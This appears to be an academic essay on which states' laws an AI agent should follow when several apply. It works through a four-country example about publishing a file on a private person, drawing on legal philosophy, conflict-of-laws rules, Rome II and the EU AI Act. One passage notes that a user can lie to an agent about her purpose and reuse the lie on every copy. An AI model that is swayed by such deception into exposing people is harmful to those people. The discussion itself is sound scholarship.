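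D's ban gives the agent stronger reasons. D's legislators probably know things about life there that a developer in A does not, for instance that a surname can reveal that someone belongs to a group that others attack. An agent that lacks this knowledge is less likely to hurt the man if it follows their law. People in D may also rely on the ban. Suppose D lets anyone look up a neighbour's address and income in a public register, and can safely do so because it is a crime to compile the entries into a file. The man cannot remove his details from the register, so he has no way to protect himself even if he knows that C allows such files. An agent that copies and publishes his entries takes advantage of D's openness while removing the safeguard that made it reasonable. In that case the agent should refuse, unless the user has a very strong reason for publishing.

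Now suppose the file contains only the man's chess tournament results, which he has already posted on his own website. D's ban covers the file because the legislators drafted the ban broadly. Raz notes that lawmakers must keep laws simple enough to understand and enforce, so an individual may sometimes have no reason to follow part of a good law. Publishing the chess results harms nobody and is unlikely to weaken D's government. The agent may therefore publish them, although this is as much a crime in D as publishing the man's address. It should still warn the user that the police might arrest her if she visits D.

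### Whether to trust the agent's judgment

The law-by-law view gives sensible answers about both files, but only if the agent can tell them apart. To do that, it has to work out whether a law protects anyone, how badly a breach would hurt them and whether the user's purpose matters more. People who want law-following AI often want it because they do not trust agents with such questions. In an early argument for the idea, O'Keefe pointed out in 2022 that law has advantages over building human values directly into a system. Law is mostly written down, people agree on it more than on values, and it comes with procedures for settling doubtful cases. An agent that decides whether each law is worth following loses much of this advantage.

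Raz answers a similar objection from the legal philosopher John Finnis. Finnis thinks a duty to obey the law would stop farmers from polluting a river even if they wrongly deny that they have a duty not to pollute it. Raz replies that farmers can also be wrong about whether they must obey the law, and lawmakers can be wrong about pollution. He adds that even if the lawmakers are right about the river, a general duty would require people to obey their mistaken laws about pensioners or the mentally ill. Everyone's judgment is fallible, and Raz thinks whether this is a reason to defer to the law depends on the person and the subject.

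AI agents have better reasons to defer than farmers do. A user can lie to an agent about why she wants a file, and if the lie works, other people can try it on every copy of the agent. It is also easier for a developer to check whether an agent follows a stated rule than whether it weighs harms well.

An AI agent may also lose less than a person does by deferring to the law. Robert Paul Wolff, another philosophical anarchist, argued that people who submit to the state's authority lose their autonomy, but an AI agent may have no autonomy to lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* replies to Wolff that people also surrender some judgment when they make promises, and that deferring on some matters may give them time to think about more important ones.

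By Raz's own test, an agent with poor moral judgment should therefore follow the law on many subjects, just as he should follow the safety rules for his tools. This largely answers the objection for an agent that works in one country. But the legislators of C and D may both have better judgment than the agent, and they disagree about the file.

### Sorting the laws in advance

Developers could do most of the judging before they release an agent, by deciding which kinds of law protect people it is likely to affect and training it to follow those. O'Keefe's 2022 definition of a law-following AI allows for this. He described such an AI as one that complies with "some defined set of human-originating rules", and explained that he did not mean every law. The set could differ between systems, and its rules would not have to come from legislation.

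A developer might decide, for example, that its agent will follow the privacy law of the country where the subject of a file lives. The agent would then refuse to publish the chess results, which is a pity but does little harm. Raz's point about the need for simple laws also applies to a developer's rules, and any rule that an agent can follow reliably will sometimes forbid harmless things or allow harmful ones. The agent would no longer have to decide whether the man's privacy was worth protecting, though it would still need some judgment to work out where he lives and whether a list of chess results counts as a file about him.

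O'Keefe also suggested that an agent in doubt about the law could ask a human lawyer or an automated system to estimate how a fair legal dispute about the action would end if everyone knew all the relevant facts. This adviser could ignore jurisdiction, which O'Keefe listed among the details that do not ultimately matter to whether an action is lawful. That is reasonable if the only doubt is which court in one country should hear the case. In the four-state case, however, the adviser must first know whose law to apply, so somebody must already have settled this when choosing the set of rules.

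O'Keefe's definition leaves open who should choose the laws an agent follows. If the developer chooses, a company in A decides whose privacy laws its agent will respect when it works for people in C and writes about people in D. Simmons would say that the company may choose well without having any right to rule these people. But it does not need such a right to restrict its own product, since a user in C who finds the agent too cautious can buy a different one. A man in D whom the agent writes about has no such choice, and he loses the protection of D's law if the developer leaves it out. The developer has a duty not to harm him, but it is a poor judge of how much exposure counts as harm if it earns money from customers who want files on people like him.

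D's parliament has a better claim to judge this, because the man in D can vote for its members and they have presumably heard from people in D who want to publish as well as people who want privacy. But the user in C cannot vote for them, and their law would limit what she can do with her agent. If C's parliament chose the rules instead, the man in D would have no vote. The two states could agree on a common set of rules, but until they do, the developer has to choose.

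Perhaps the most defensible choice is the division Kant's argument suggested, with D's law governing facts about people in D and C's law governing the treatment of the user. The developer would then need a general method for matching disputes to countries. Courts already have such methods, because they have long had to decide whose law applies to a contract or an injury involving more than one country.

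## The view that conflict-of-laws rules should decide

When a Swedish lorry hits a French cyclist in Belgium, a judge uses the rules of the conflict of laws, also called private international law, to determine which country's law governs the cyclist's claim. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* suggests using the field's established principles to decide which country's laws an AI agent should follow. Many lawyers would probably find this the obvious answer.

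One advantage of this view is that nobody has to show that the agent belongs to a country, because conflict-of-laws rules work just as well for a foreign company that does business somewhere once. Another is that the rules select a law for each dispute rather than for each person, so the same agent can fall under C's law for a contract and D's law for an injury. Svantesson, in *AI and Private International Law*, thinks AI raises few problems new to the field. He expects that the more an AI system's work resembles a human's, the more courts will face questions they already know from the internet. But he admits that lawyers have made remarkably little progress on those questions.

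### Which court and which law

The conflict of laws determines which country's courts may hear a case and which country's law the court should apply, and the two countries can differ. In *Forward to the Past*, Jan von Hein imagines a British company whose AI system harms someone in Switzerland. If a court in the European Union hears the case, it will use the EU's rules to find the applicable law. Those rules will normally lead it to Swiss law, although Switzerland is not a member.

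People can often avoid the second question by agreeing on a law in advance. Goldsmith (1998) notes in *Against Cyberanarchy* that anyone who bought a Dell computer from the company's website agreed that Texas law governed claims about the site. He calls laws that people can replace by agreement default laws. Mandatory laws apply whatever the parties have agreed, usually to protect people from themselves or to protect third parties. In the four-state case, the developer and the user in C can choose almost any law for their contract, but the man in D has not agreed to any law.

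Criminal law works differently again, because courts do not normally apply another country's criminal law. In Goldsmith's example, someone standing in Virginia shoots and kills a person across the border in Tennessee. A Tennessee court will ask only whether Tennessee's law covers the shooting, rather than compare the two states' laws and choose one. If Tennessee's law doesn't cover it, the court will dismiss the case.

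This limits how much the view can help with the file. D's ban is a criminal law, so a prosecutor in D will ask whether the ban covers the publication, and a prosecutor in C will ask whether it is a crime in C. Neither will ask which law should prevail. Conflict rules will select a single law only if the dispute takes another form, for example if the man in D sues for damages.

### Five connecting factors

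A connecting factor is a fact, such as residence or the place of harm, that links a case to one country's law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* lists five that could determine which country's law binds an AI agent: the locations of its servers, its developer, its deployer, its user and the people it affects.

The argument for using the servers' location is that the state where they are can inspect them, seize them or switch them off. But servers are the easiest of the five to move. Johnson and Post (1996) also pointed out in *Law And Borders* that people using the internet seldom know where a server is, so they can't tell from its location which rules apply. Even Goldsmith, who rejects most of what they say, gives servers little weight. In a copyright dispute, he thinks the country where the material came from and the countries where people used it have much better claims than the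 country of a server that merely linked to it. Under this factor, B's law applies in the four-state case, and the agent needs a licence.

The developer's country can regulate what its own companies do abroad, and it can usually enforce its decisions because their offices and bank accounts are there. A single law would also cover everything the agent did, which would make compliance simple. But it is not always clear where an AI system was developed. Svantesson imagines an Italian company that keeps its model and training data on servers in the United States and Singapore, while the staff who work on it are in India and Nigeria. He says that only a lawyer would think the training must have one location. A court could look for the centre of gravity of the operation, or decide that the training took place in all of these countries at once. It might also have to decide whether two hours' work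 by an employee during a stopover in Singapore counts.

Using the developer's home would be simpler than using the place where it did the work. But companies can still move or re-register to avoid a strict law, as they could under the derivative version. Under this factor, A's law applies and the agent may publish.

The deployer decides who may use the agent and for what, and can stop it if something goes wrong. That is a good reason to hold the deployer responsible for it. But a large company can choose its law by choosing which of its subsidiaries signs the contracts. As before, the result is A's law or B's, depending on which company runs the agent.

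The user gives the instruction, and she is more likely to know her own country's law than any other country's. Her location at a given moment is easy to disguise. Johnson and Post observed that a determined person can make her connection appear to come from another country. Goldsmith addresses problems of this kind by using more lasting facts, such as where someone has her permanent home. The agent may publish because the user lives in C.

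The harm occurs in the affected person's country, and that country's government has the most obvious interest in preventing it. This factor is the hardest for the developer to manipulate, because the developer cannot move the person. Claimants can sometimes stretch it, though. Svantesson describes a dispute in which an Australian candle company sued in New South Wales after a former employee registered its trademark in China. The court said that an Australian company's economic loss always occurs in Australia. By that reasoning, a company that loses money because of an AI agent can nearly always claim that the harm occurred at home. The man in the file lives in D, so D's law applies under this factor without any stretching, and the agent must refuse.

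We cannot settle the matter by counting how many factors favour publication. Goldsmith gives the example of a victim who is given poison in one state, falls ill in a second and dies in a third, to show that we cannot tell from the facts alone where a wrong took place. A legal system has to decide which fact matters most, and it needs a reason.

### The law of the place of damage

The European Union has a rule for choosing the governing law for most torts (civil wrongs, such as careless injury, for which the victim can sue). Article 4(1) of *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2007), known as Rome II, applies the law of "the country in which the damage occurs", regardless of where the event that caused the damage took place or where that event had indirect consequences.

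Suppose an agent running in B for a user in C sends a wrong command to the heating system of a house in D, and a pipe bursts. Under the general rule, D's law governs the house owner's claim. The location of the servers is irrelevant. If the owner also lost a week's income from her shop in C while she dealt with the flood, that loss doesn't change which law applies, because it is an indirect consequence.

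The European Union defends the rule as a fair balance between the person claimed to be liable and the person harmed. Von Hein explains that someone whose actions may cause harm abroad can usually anticipate this and find out about the law there. The victim can rely on the standards of the place where she has put her body or property, and can insure herself accordingly. The rule also makes people pay for harm they cause in other countries.

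The general rule has exceptions. If both parties habitually live in the same country, that country's law applies instead, since they will probably sue and be insured there. A court can also depart from the rule if the case is manifestly more closely connected with another country, and the parties may in some circumstances choose a law themselves. A separate rule for defective products starts with the law of the victim's home country, provided that the producer sold the product there and could have foreseen this. If that test fails, the court tries the country where the victim acquired the product, then the country where the damage occurred, and finally the producer's home country. Von Hein finds this sequence unwieldy and its results not wholly convincing. The applicable law could therefore depend on whether a court treats a faulty AI agent as a product.

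Rome II, the best-known rule on cross-border harm, does not cover violations of privacy or defamation, so even a court in the EU would have to use its own country's rules for the claim of the man in D. German rules, for instance, are more favorable to claimants than Rome II and can take account of where the wrongdoer acted as well as where the injury occurred. Rome II does not cover criminal cases either. If it did apply to the file, it would give the man the protection of D's law, unless a court found a much closer connection to another country. The reasons for that rule may still be good ones.

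Rome II also concerns the liability of people and organisations, not of AI agents. The English text mentions "unincorporated" bodies, which a bold judge might extend to an AI system, but von Hein points out that the German text suggests a narrower reading. He would use separate conflict rules to decide which country's law determines whether an AI system is a legal person. For now, a court can use Rome II to determine which law governs the developer's liability for a burst pipe, and a developer who wants to avoid liability has a reason to make its agent follow that law.

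### A statute that sets its own reach

Legislators can state in a statute which foreigners it covers instead of leaving these matters to general conflict rules. The EU did this in its AI Act. Article 2(1) covers companies that sell or supply AI systems in the EU, wherever those companies are, and deployers located in the EU. It also covers providers and deployers in other countries if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". A provider is, roughly, a company that puts an AI system on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority other than for personal, non-professional purposes, so a business customer can be one.

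The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and Article 2 has applied since 2 February 2025. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 but left Article 2(1) unchanged. It postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that recognise people's emotions, to 2 December 2027. For systems that are products, or safety parts of products, covered by certain other EU laws, it postponed them to 2 August 2028. It also added bans, which have applied since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

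Svantesson thinks the rule about output has a fair purpose but may reach further than the EU intended. He imagines an AI system outside Europe that generates new sounds for music software. If someone uses the software in the EU, the Act covers the system, even though it is harmless and its makers may have had nothing to do with Europe. They might have few duties in practice, because the strictest requirements are for high-risk systems. But a company can still come under the Act because of what other people do with its output.

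Svantesson also worries about what would happen if every country copied the EU. Foreign providers of high-risk AI systems must appoint a representative in the EU before offering those systems there. An Australian company therefore has to pay for a representative that a Swedish company doesn't need, even though the EU says that applying the same rules to everyone creates a level playing field. If ninety countries made the same demand, a small developer with customers in all of them might need ninety representatives.

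If D were in the EU, people there would presumably be using the agent's output when they read the file, so the Act could cover the agent's provider. But the Act has no general ban on compiling files about private people, and Article 2 leaves data protection to the EU's other laws. If the user in C wanted the file for purely personal reasons, she would not have a deployer's obligations. So the Act could apply to the publication without determining whether the agent may go ahead.

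For about ten years, Svantesson has proposed a different basis for jurisdiction online, called "market sovereignty". A state's claim to jurisdiction would be justified if the state can effectively destroy the market that the conduct relates to, wherever the people, acts or things involved are. He sees signs that countries are moving in this direction. Article 2(1) is partly about who is on the EU market, jurisdiction under Australian law increasingly depends on whether a company carries on business in Australia, and American courts have asked since 1945 whether a defendant has "minimum contacts" with a state.

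The test suits an agent that sells loans or books hotels. A lender with customers in France is on the French market, and France could presumably close that market to it. The test works less well for the man in D, because he is not a customer and the agent may have no other connection with D. If the developer sells nothing there, D has no market to close. If it does sell there, D's jurisdiction over the file would come from sales to other people, which are unrelated to the harm to him. A small country also has less power over a company that would not mind losing its customers there. Svantesson himself says that market-based tests need safeguards. He wants states to show a substantial connection and a legitimate interest, and courts to balance the interests involved, much as some already do when they decline a case that another country's court is better placed to hear.

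### Whether territory still matters online

All these rules assume that states should govern conduct according to where it happens or whom it affects. Johnson and Post rejected this assumption for the internet in 1996, and Goldsmith defended it in 1998. Their debate continued until 2002, and Holland's *The Failure of the Rule of Law in Cyberspace?* calls it highly influential.

Johnson and Post argued that the internet had broken four links between location and law. A state could no longer control what happened online, because messages crossed borders too easily. The effects of online conduct were no longer strongest nearby, since a website in Brazil affected people in Brazil no more than one in Belgium did. The people of one territory had no better claim than any others to make the rules. And crossing a border no longer gave people notice that new laws applied, because they didn't know when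 they had crossed one.

They also argued that if Minnesota could regulate gambling on foreign websites that its residents visited, as it claimed at the time, then Singapore and Iraq could regulate American websites for the same reason, and every website would have to obey every country's laws at once. They suggested treating cyberspace as a separate place, with rules made by the people who use it. They thought states should usually respect those rules, just as states often respect each other's laws.

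Goldsmith answered that people online are still in a physical place, and so are the people they harm. States have long regulated foreign conduct with local effects. He cited a case in which the US Supreme Court applied American competition law to London reinsurers, companies that insure other insurers, although their conduct was legal in England. Either country's law would have had effects in the other, because applying American law affected business in England and applying English law would have affected customers in America.

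Goldsmith's main example is CompuServe, an early internet provider with offices and staff in Germany. In December 1995, Bavarian officials threatened to prosecute it for carrying discussion groups with illegal pornography. It did not have the technology to block the groups in Germany alone, so it blocked them for its customers everywhere. Critics of national regulation often cited this as a warning, but Goldsmith points out that CompuServe later gave its German customers software for blocking the groups themselves and began looking for a way to filter them only in Germany. He expected this kind of control to get cheaper, until online publishers could choose where to make their material available, much as newspapers choose where to sell their copies.

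Goldsmith's argument about notice is stronger than the opposing one when applied to AI agents. He imagines a bookshop in Seattle that sells *Lady Chatterley's Lover* online to two anonymous customers, without knowing that one of them lives in Singapore, where the book is illegal. It seems unfair to punish the shop if it had no easy way of finding out. But an agent that has compiled a file on a man, including his address, already has a record that he lives in D. The developer could make it decline such requests about people in D without changing how it handles other requests, so users in C would lose much less than CompuServe's customers did.

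Johnson and Post's proposal also offers less freedom than it seems to. AI developers and their users would probably allow a great deal if they made their own law for agents, since people like the man in D would have no part in making it. But Johnson and Post thought states should defer to online rules only if those rules did not seriously affect the vital interests of people who never visit the online space. The file can harm the man in D even if he has never used an AI agent, so by their test D would not have to defer if the file put him in danger.

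Neither side shows that D's law should prevail over C's. Goldsmith believes that a state may regulate conduct that causes harm within its territory, and he accepts that several states can legitimately regulate the same conduct. He says the hope that conflict rules would always yield one governing law had already faded in the twentieth century.

### When a state may burden an outsider

Goldsmith thinks the treatment of CompuServe was fair partly because the company profited from being in Germany and could have left. That reasoning does not justify D's treatment of the user in C if she has never been to D and earns nothing there. D may have a strong interest in protecting the man, but an interest in controlling someone does not by itself give a state the right to do so.

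In *Rights, Fairness, and Choice of Law* (1989), the legal scholar Lea Brilmayer approaches this problem through the rights of individuals. These are mostly negative rights, which protect people from interference but do not entitle them to help. They act as "shields rather than swords" and set the conditions a state must meet before it may legitimately use force against someone. If people have such rights, D cannot justify punishing the user merely by showing how much this would advance its policy. It must also show that something about the user makes the punishment fair.

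D's government might argue that the user deliberately had a file published about someone she knew to be living there. That connects her to D much more strongly than the makers of a foreign AI system are connected to the EU when someone there uses music software containing the system's sounds. The user could reply that she never left C, where anyone may publish such files, and that knowing where a man lives does not put her under his government's authority. Her reply seems reasonable if the file contains his chess results. It seems much weaker if the file tells a stalker when he is at home, though helping a stalker is wrong whatever D's law says.

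A right that works as a shield protects the user against D, but it does not give the man in D a claim that other countries must apply D's law for him. A developer who makes an agent follow D's law uses no state power against anyone. The user may be annoyed that the agent refuses, but nobody has fined or arrested her, and she can still compile the file herself. So it might be wrong for D to punish her and still right for the developer to build an agent that follows D's law.

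### Whose conflict rules

No single set of conflict-of-laws rules applies worldwide, a gap in the lawyers' answer that judges do not notice in their daily work. *Private International Law and Artificial Intelligence* describes these rules as usually domestic or regional. As Goldsmith says, each court applies its own country's rules, so the choice of court often determines the choice of law.

Even courts in neighbouring countries may apply different laws to the same accident. Von Hein gives the example of a traffic accident connected only with France and Germany. A French court must find the applicable law under an international convention on traffic accidents that France has joined, while a German court must use Rome II.

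A judge in Berlin applies the conflict rules that bind German courts. An AI agent doesn't sit in any court, so if it is told to follow the law that conflict rules select, it must first choose between the conflict rules of A, B, C and D. It would need a further rule to make that choice, and if that rule came from one of the four states, the agent would again have to choose which state's rule to use.

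The agent could use the rules of whichever court is most likely to hear the case. But claimants can often choose the court whose law suits them best, which lawyers call forum shopping. The man in D would probably prefer to sue at home. If the developer has no money in D, the man may win and collect nothing, because other countries often refuse to enforce foreign judgments that conflict with their own policies. He might then have to sue in A, under A's conflict rules. A criminal case would be no easier for D's authorities. Goldsmith notes that countries normally extradite people only for acts that are crimes in both countries, and publishing the file is not a crime in C.

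The gap would close if all countries adopted the same conflict rules. The EU already has common rules for many torts. Pinheiro (2026), in *Law Applicable to International AI Torts, A Note on a Forthcoming Contribution*, finds that AI torts raise largely the same choice-of-law issues in Portugal and Germany, and that both countries deal with them mainly through EU instruments. The obvious place to agree on rules for the rest of the world is the Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), an intergovernmental body with 93 members that drafts treaties in this field.

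The HCCH has not begun to draft anything on AI. In January 2026, its staff reported on related work by the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL). UNCITRAL had adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, which countries can choose to enact. Article 5 recognises contracts that automated systems make or carry out, and Article 7 contains rules for attributing a system's actions to a person or company. If an agent orders a printer, a court can therefore treat the order as the act of a person or company. But the HCCH's *Private International Law Aspects of the Digital Economy* (2026) notes that the Model Law does not settle where the parties to an automated contract are, or which connecting factors matter if the contract does not name a law or a court.

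The HCCH's *Conclusions & Decisions* (2026) records that its governing council, meeting from 3 to 6 March 2026, asked the staff to keep monitoring AI and automated contracting, if they have the resources, and to report back in 2027. Anything beyond monitoring, such as developing a set of rules, would need a new decision. The council next meets from 2 to 5 March 2027, and none of the papers listed so far on the HCCH's *Council on General Affairs and Policy* page is about AI.

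A separate HCCH project has got further. It has produced a draft treaty on what courts should do when people bring the same or related cases in several countries, and the council will decide in 2027 whether to take it to the next stage. The treaty would help settle which court hears a case, but not which law the court applies. Even a treaty on applicable law might leave out disputes like the one over the file. Goldsmith expects countries to harmonise their laws where their interests converge, as they do on much of criminal law, but C and D disagree about whether publishing the file should be a crime.

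Until countries agree, a developer could choose a set of conflict rules and build its agent to use them everywhere. It might copy Rome II's general rule and extend it to privacy. The agent would then follow the rule because the developer thought it was a good one, not because it was EU law. This avoids the regress, but the developer has to defend its choice with reasons that do not depend on any state's authority.

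### Applying legally and binding morally

Even if every country had the same conflict rules, it would not follow that anyone has a moral duty to obey the law they select. Goldsmith remarks that the island of Tobago could pass a law purporting to bind the whole world. He is making a point about enforcement, but the example also shows that a country's courts can hold that a law applies to someone even if it gives her no reason to obey it. The Norwegian in Oslo would do nothing wrong by ignoring Tobago's law. Goldsmith defends only states' jurisdiction over online conduct and takes no position on whether particular regulations are good.

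One reply is that conflict rules are more than claims to power. Rome II's general rule is meant to be fair to both sides, and a rule can deserve respect because it gives people in different countries a settled way to resolve disputes. As Waldron said of the French company in New Zealand, such rules can be somewhat arbitrary and still be justified. If all four states used the same fair rule, the natural duty of justice would give the developer a good reason to follow it. But that reason for the agent to follow the selected law depends on the rule being both fair and shared, and C and D may not have a rule in common.

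Another reply is that the developer only wants to stay out of legal trouble, so the moral question doesn't arise. That is a sensible aim for a company, but it would make the agent heed laws in proportion to the risk of enforcement. The agent would respect D's privacy law if the developer had a bank account in D and ignore the law if the developer closed the account, and the man's safety should not depend on that.

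The reasons behind the place-of-damage rule are stronger than either reply because they apply whichever court hears the case and whether or not D can enforce its judgment. The developer can foresee that an agent that compiles files on people abroad will sometimes harm them there. The man in D, who has arranged his life under D's law, can do very little to protect himself from an agent in another country. These are good reasons for the agent to follow D's law when it handles facts about him, but they do not cancel the other states' laws. B can still require a licence for what happens on its servers, and C can still regulate how the agent treats its user. These laws all belong to what Svantesson calls the contextual legal system, which consists of all the norms, from any state, that apply to one activity.

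## What an agent should do when several states' laws apply at once

A driver who speeds in Norway usually has to think only about Norwegian law. Online, the number of relevant laws depends much more on what a person does. Svantesson (2019), in *A Vision for the Future of Private International Law and the Internet*, imagines a woman in Canada who emails someone in China about a person in Romania, which makes three countries' laws relevant. If she instead posts something on an American social media site where she has friends in a hundred countries, her contextual legal system (the laws relevant to what she is doing) may include the laws of all of them.

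An AI agent does both kinds of work. When it helps the user in C write to her landlord, probably only C's law matters. When it puts the file online, people in nearly every country can read it, so a real case would involve many more states than four.

Svantesson argues in *Are we Stuck in an Era of Jurisdictional Hyper-Regulation?* that we have lived in an era of "hyper regulation" since about 2015. He says hyper regulation occurs when someone's contextual legal system is so complex that she cannot comply with it, and the risk that a state will enforce at least part of it is more than theoretical. A company that sells an agent in ninety countries, and has offices and bank accounts in many of them, could easily meet both conditions.

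Some laws make it harder than others to comply with several states' laws at once. Svantesson considers how little contact with a country brings a person under its law, and whether the law requires her to act or only to refrain. A ban on publishing addresses is easier to comply with than a duty to register with a foreign office, because she may comply with the ban without knowing about it. He rates the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, badly on both criteria because it covers foreign companies that merely offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there, and it requires some active steps.

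### Laws that add up and laws that conflict

In the four-state case, the agent can comply with all four states' laws by not publishing the file, since none of them requires publication. Each such law removes some of the agent's options, and the agent can comply with all of them as long as one option is left.

Now suppose a court in C finds that the man in D took deposits from families in C for building work he never did. The court orders the developer, which has customers in C, to have the agent publish the file as a warning. Publication is still a crime in D. This is a true conflict, because one state requires what another forbids. The developer will break one state's law whatever the agent does.

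Svantesson also counts it as a clash when one state imposes a duty that contradicts a right in another. Such clashes can be bitter, but it is still possible to comply with both laws. In 2000, a Paris court ordered Yahoo to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Yahoo asked an American court to declare the order unenforceable in the United States, and the judge did so on First Amendment grounds. An appeals court dismissed Yahoo's case in 2006 without settling the First Amendment issue. Svantesson thinks it may have been reasonable both for the French court to apply French law in France and for the American court to refuse to enforce its judgment. No American law required Yahoo to host the auctions, so it could have obeyed the French order without breaking the law at home.

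A Canadian court relied on the same distinction in a dispute between Google and Equustek, a small technology company. In 2017, Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order that Google remove a rival firm's websites from its search results worldwide. Google then won a ruling in California that blocked enforcement in the United States, and asked the court in British Columbia to change the order. The court refused in 2018, because the American ruling did not show that the order required Google to break American law.

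Laws that conflict are probably less common than laws the agent can obey together, but even routine rules can conflict. B's inspectors might require the agent to keep its records for five years, while D requires it to delete facts about a resident as soon as he asks.

### Obeying the strictest law

The simplest policy is for the agent to do only what every applicable law allows. In the four-state case, it would refuse to publish the file. It would not have to decide whether C or D has the better view of privacy, and no state could complain that the agent had broken its law.

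The more states' laws apply to an act, the more likely it is that at least one of them bans it. Suppose, for illustration, that each state independently has a 2% chance of banning a given act. If the laws of 190 states apply, the chance that all of them allow the act is 0.98^190, or about 2%, so the chance that at least one bans it is about 98%. The same calculation gives about 6% for an email that involves three states and about 87% for a post that involves a hundred.

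States copy each other's statutes, inherit law from the same empires and carry out the same treaties, so a ban in one country makes a ban in a similar country more likely. If the average probability of a ban stays at 2%, this clustering lowers the chance that at least one state bans the act. If the 190 states formed 19 blocs of ten, and the members of each bloc always had the same law, the chance would fall to about 32%. If all 190 states always agreed, it would be 2%. The chance could rise only if states tended to ban things because others allowed them, which seems much rarer.

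But most tasks involve more than one act. If a task requires ten acts, and bans on different acts are independent of each other, the chance that at least one of the 19 blocs forbids some part of the task is back at 98%. An agent that books a trip, compares medicines and writes a joke about a politician could easily do something that one of the blocs forbids.

We could make obeying the strictest law less burdensome by letting the agent ignore grossly unjust laws and the laws of states with hardly any connection to the task. *Comment on a New Jurisprudential Framework for Jurisdiction* (2015) shares Johnson and Post's worry that a rule based on local effects could let every state regulate every website. But an agent that decides which connections are strong enough is no longer just obeying the strictest law.

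The policy also gives the most restrictive state power over people elsewhere. According to *(Private) International Law for a Digitalised World* (2020), on the European Association of Private International Law's blog, a court order to remove something worldwide takes effect everywhere once a large platform complies, without any other country's court having to recognise it. A developer who always chose the strictest law would give legislators the same reach without their having to ask for it. Svantesson thinks a race to the strictest laws would seriously harm the internet's usefulness.

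An agent that follows every rule exactly might also be stricter than legislators intended. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, discuss what would happen if automated systems monitored all compliance with the GDPR, which authorities now enforce selectively. Rules that officials rarely enforce would then be enforced consistently, even where legislators never meant them to apply so aggressively. Every country has some rules like this, and the agent would follow those of every country whose laws applied to it.

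In the variant with the court order, the policy doesn't determine what the agent should do, because neither law is stricter than the other. A developer could add a rule that a ban always overrides a command, on the theory that doing nothing is safer. But here doing nothing might mean more families lose their deposits.

### Varying behaviour by place

An agent could instead follow each country's law within that country. Google tried this when European law gave people a right to have links about them removed from searches for their names. In 2015, the CNIL, France's data protection authority, told Google to remove such links from every version of its search engine. According to European Law Blog's *Google v CNIL Case C-507/17* (2019), Google removed them only from its European versions and blocked them for anyone searching from France. The CNIL fined Google €100,000.

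In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union largely sided with Google, holding that a search engine that must remove links under EU law has to remove them from its versions for all member states, but not from every version worldwide. According to the court's press release, *Arrêt dans l'affaire C-507/17* (2019), the search engine must also take measures to discourage people in the EU from reaching the links through its foreign versions. The court noted that many other countries do not recognise a right to have links removed, or approach it differently. It added that the EU's legislature could still require worldwide removal, because what people read abroad can affect someone in the EU.

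DataGuidance, a legal news service, reports that the CNIL took the ruling to mean that an authority could still order worldwide removal in some cases, because EU law neither requires nor prohibits it. In March 2020, France's highest administrative court annulled the fine.

The judgment is encouraging for developers because it accepts that a company may treat people differently in different places and that some people will get around the barrier. An agent that publishes online can often block something only in certain places, which is less crude than blocking it for everyone, as CompuServe did.

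In the four-state case, the agent would publish the file but hide it from readers in D. Whether this is enough depends on what D's ban is for. Hiding the file would mostly protect the man if he mainly fears gossip among his neighbours and colleagues, but not if he fears a former business partner who now lives in C. The agent would also still be breaking D's ban if it covers any publication about a resident, wherever the readers are.

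The policy can sometimes remove a true conflict. C's court wants to warn families in C. If its order covers only readers there, and D's law covers only what people in D can read, the agent can comply with both by showing the file only in C. An agent should therefore check whether it can split an action by place before it concludes that two laws conflict. Some actions can't be split, such as a payment, which either goes through or doesn't, or the deletion of a record, which removes it in every country.

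If every service adapted itself to each country, people might end up with separate national internets, which Svantesson thinks would be the end of the internet as we know it. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) predicts a different split, in the systems that record who is behind each agent. It describes a Chinese system that its operators planned to launch in the third quarter of 2026. A service that deals with a registered agent learns that a verified person or company is behind it, but not who. The police ministry has the person's name and the State Information Center, another government body, has the link to the agent, but neither has both. To identify the person, a legal authority must compel both to hand over what they have.

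He and colleagues then imagine two countries, X and Y, where only X's courts keep the authorities in check. If Y asks X to identify the person behind an agent, X must refuse unless the request meets X's own standards of due process. They conclude that the agent economy "fragments at the rule-of-law boundary". This is a deduction from their framework, not a finding from data. Some of them work for bodies that help run the Chinese system, and they don't say which side of the boundary China falls on.

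The deduction seems sound, but it covers only who can trace an agent, not what the agent may do. C and D are both decent states, so there is no such boundary between them, and C could help D's police identify the user if C's own procedures allowed it. But the two states would still disagree about the file. Yahoo's dispute was between France and the United States, so agents may have to behave differently even in countries that trust each other's courts.

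### Ranking the states' claims

When the agent can't split an action by place, it might follow the law of the state with the strongest claim. Svantesson would judge such claims by whether the state has a substantial connection to the matter and a legitimate interest in it, and by balancing the interests involved. He wants the same safeguards for market-based tests.

He would apply these criteria to individual rules, not to a country's law as a whole. Suppose a company in country A sells something to a customer in country B. B has a good claim to apply its consumer protection law to the sale, a weaker claim to apply its rules on how companies govern themselves, and no claim to apply its marriage law to the seller's employees.

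In the original four-state case, D's ban probably ranks first, because it protects a resident of D from exposure and C loses little if one agent declines to publish what the user may still publish herself. In the variant, C's claim is much stronger, because the man took money from families there and the order is meant to protect others like them. C might then rank above D, at least if the file contains only what those families need to know. The ranking can change even though D's law and the man's home stay the same, because a court's finding of fraud counts for much more than the user's wish to publish.

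The EU's rules on which courts may hear a case already contain a partial ranking. In a judgment that Svantesson discusses, the Court of Justice held that someone whose personality rights an online publication has violated can sue for all the damage either where the publisher is established or where she has the centre of her interests. In any other member state where people can read the publication, she can sue only for the damage in that state. If all the countries involved had this rule, D's courts and those of the publisher's home country could decide the whole dispute about the file, while courts in other countries where people read it could deal only with the harm there. This sensibly narrows a hundred countries to two, but those two may be the ones that disagree.

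It also matters who does the ranking. The legal scholar Chris Reed notes that a judge deciding whether a national law covers someone abroad assesses the law's claim from inside her own legal system. He argues that online, the claim's legitimacy depends on how it looks from outside that system. Judges in C and D will each naturally find their own state's interest legitimate. A developer in A may not be neutral either, because its customers pay it to publish such files.

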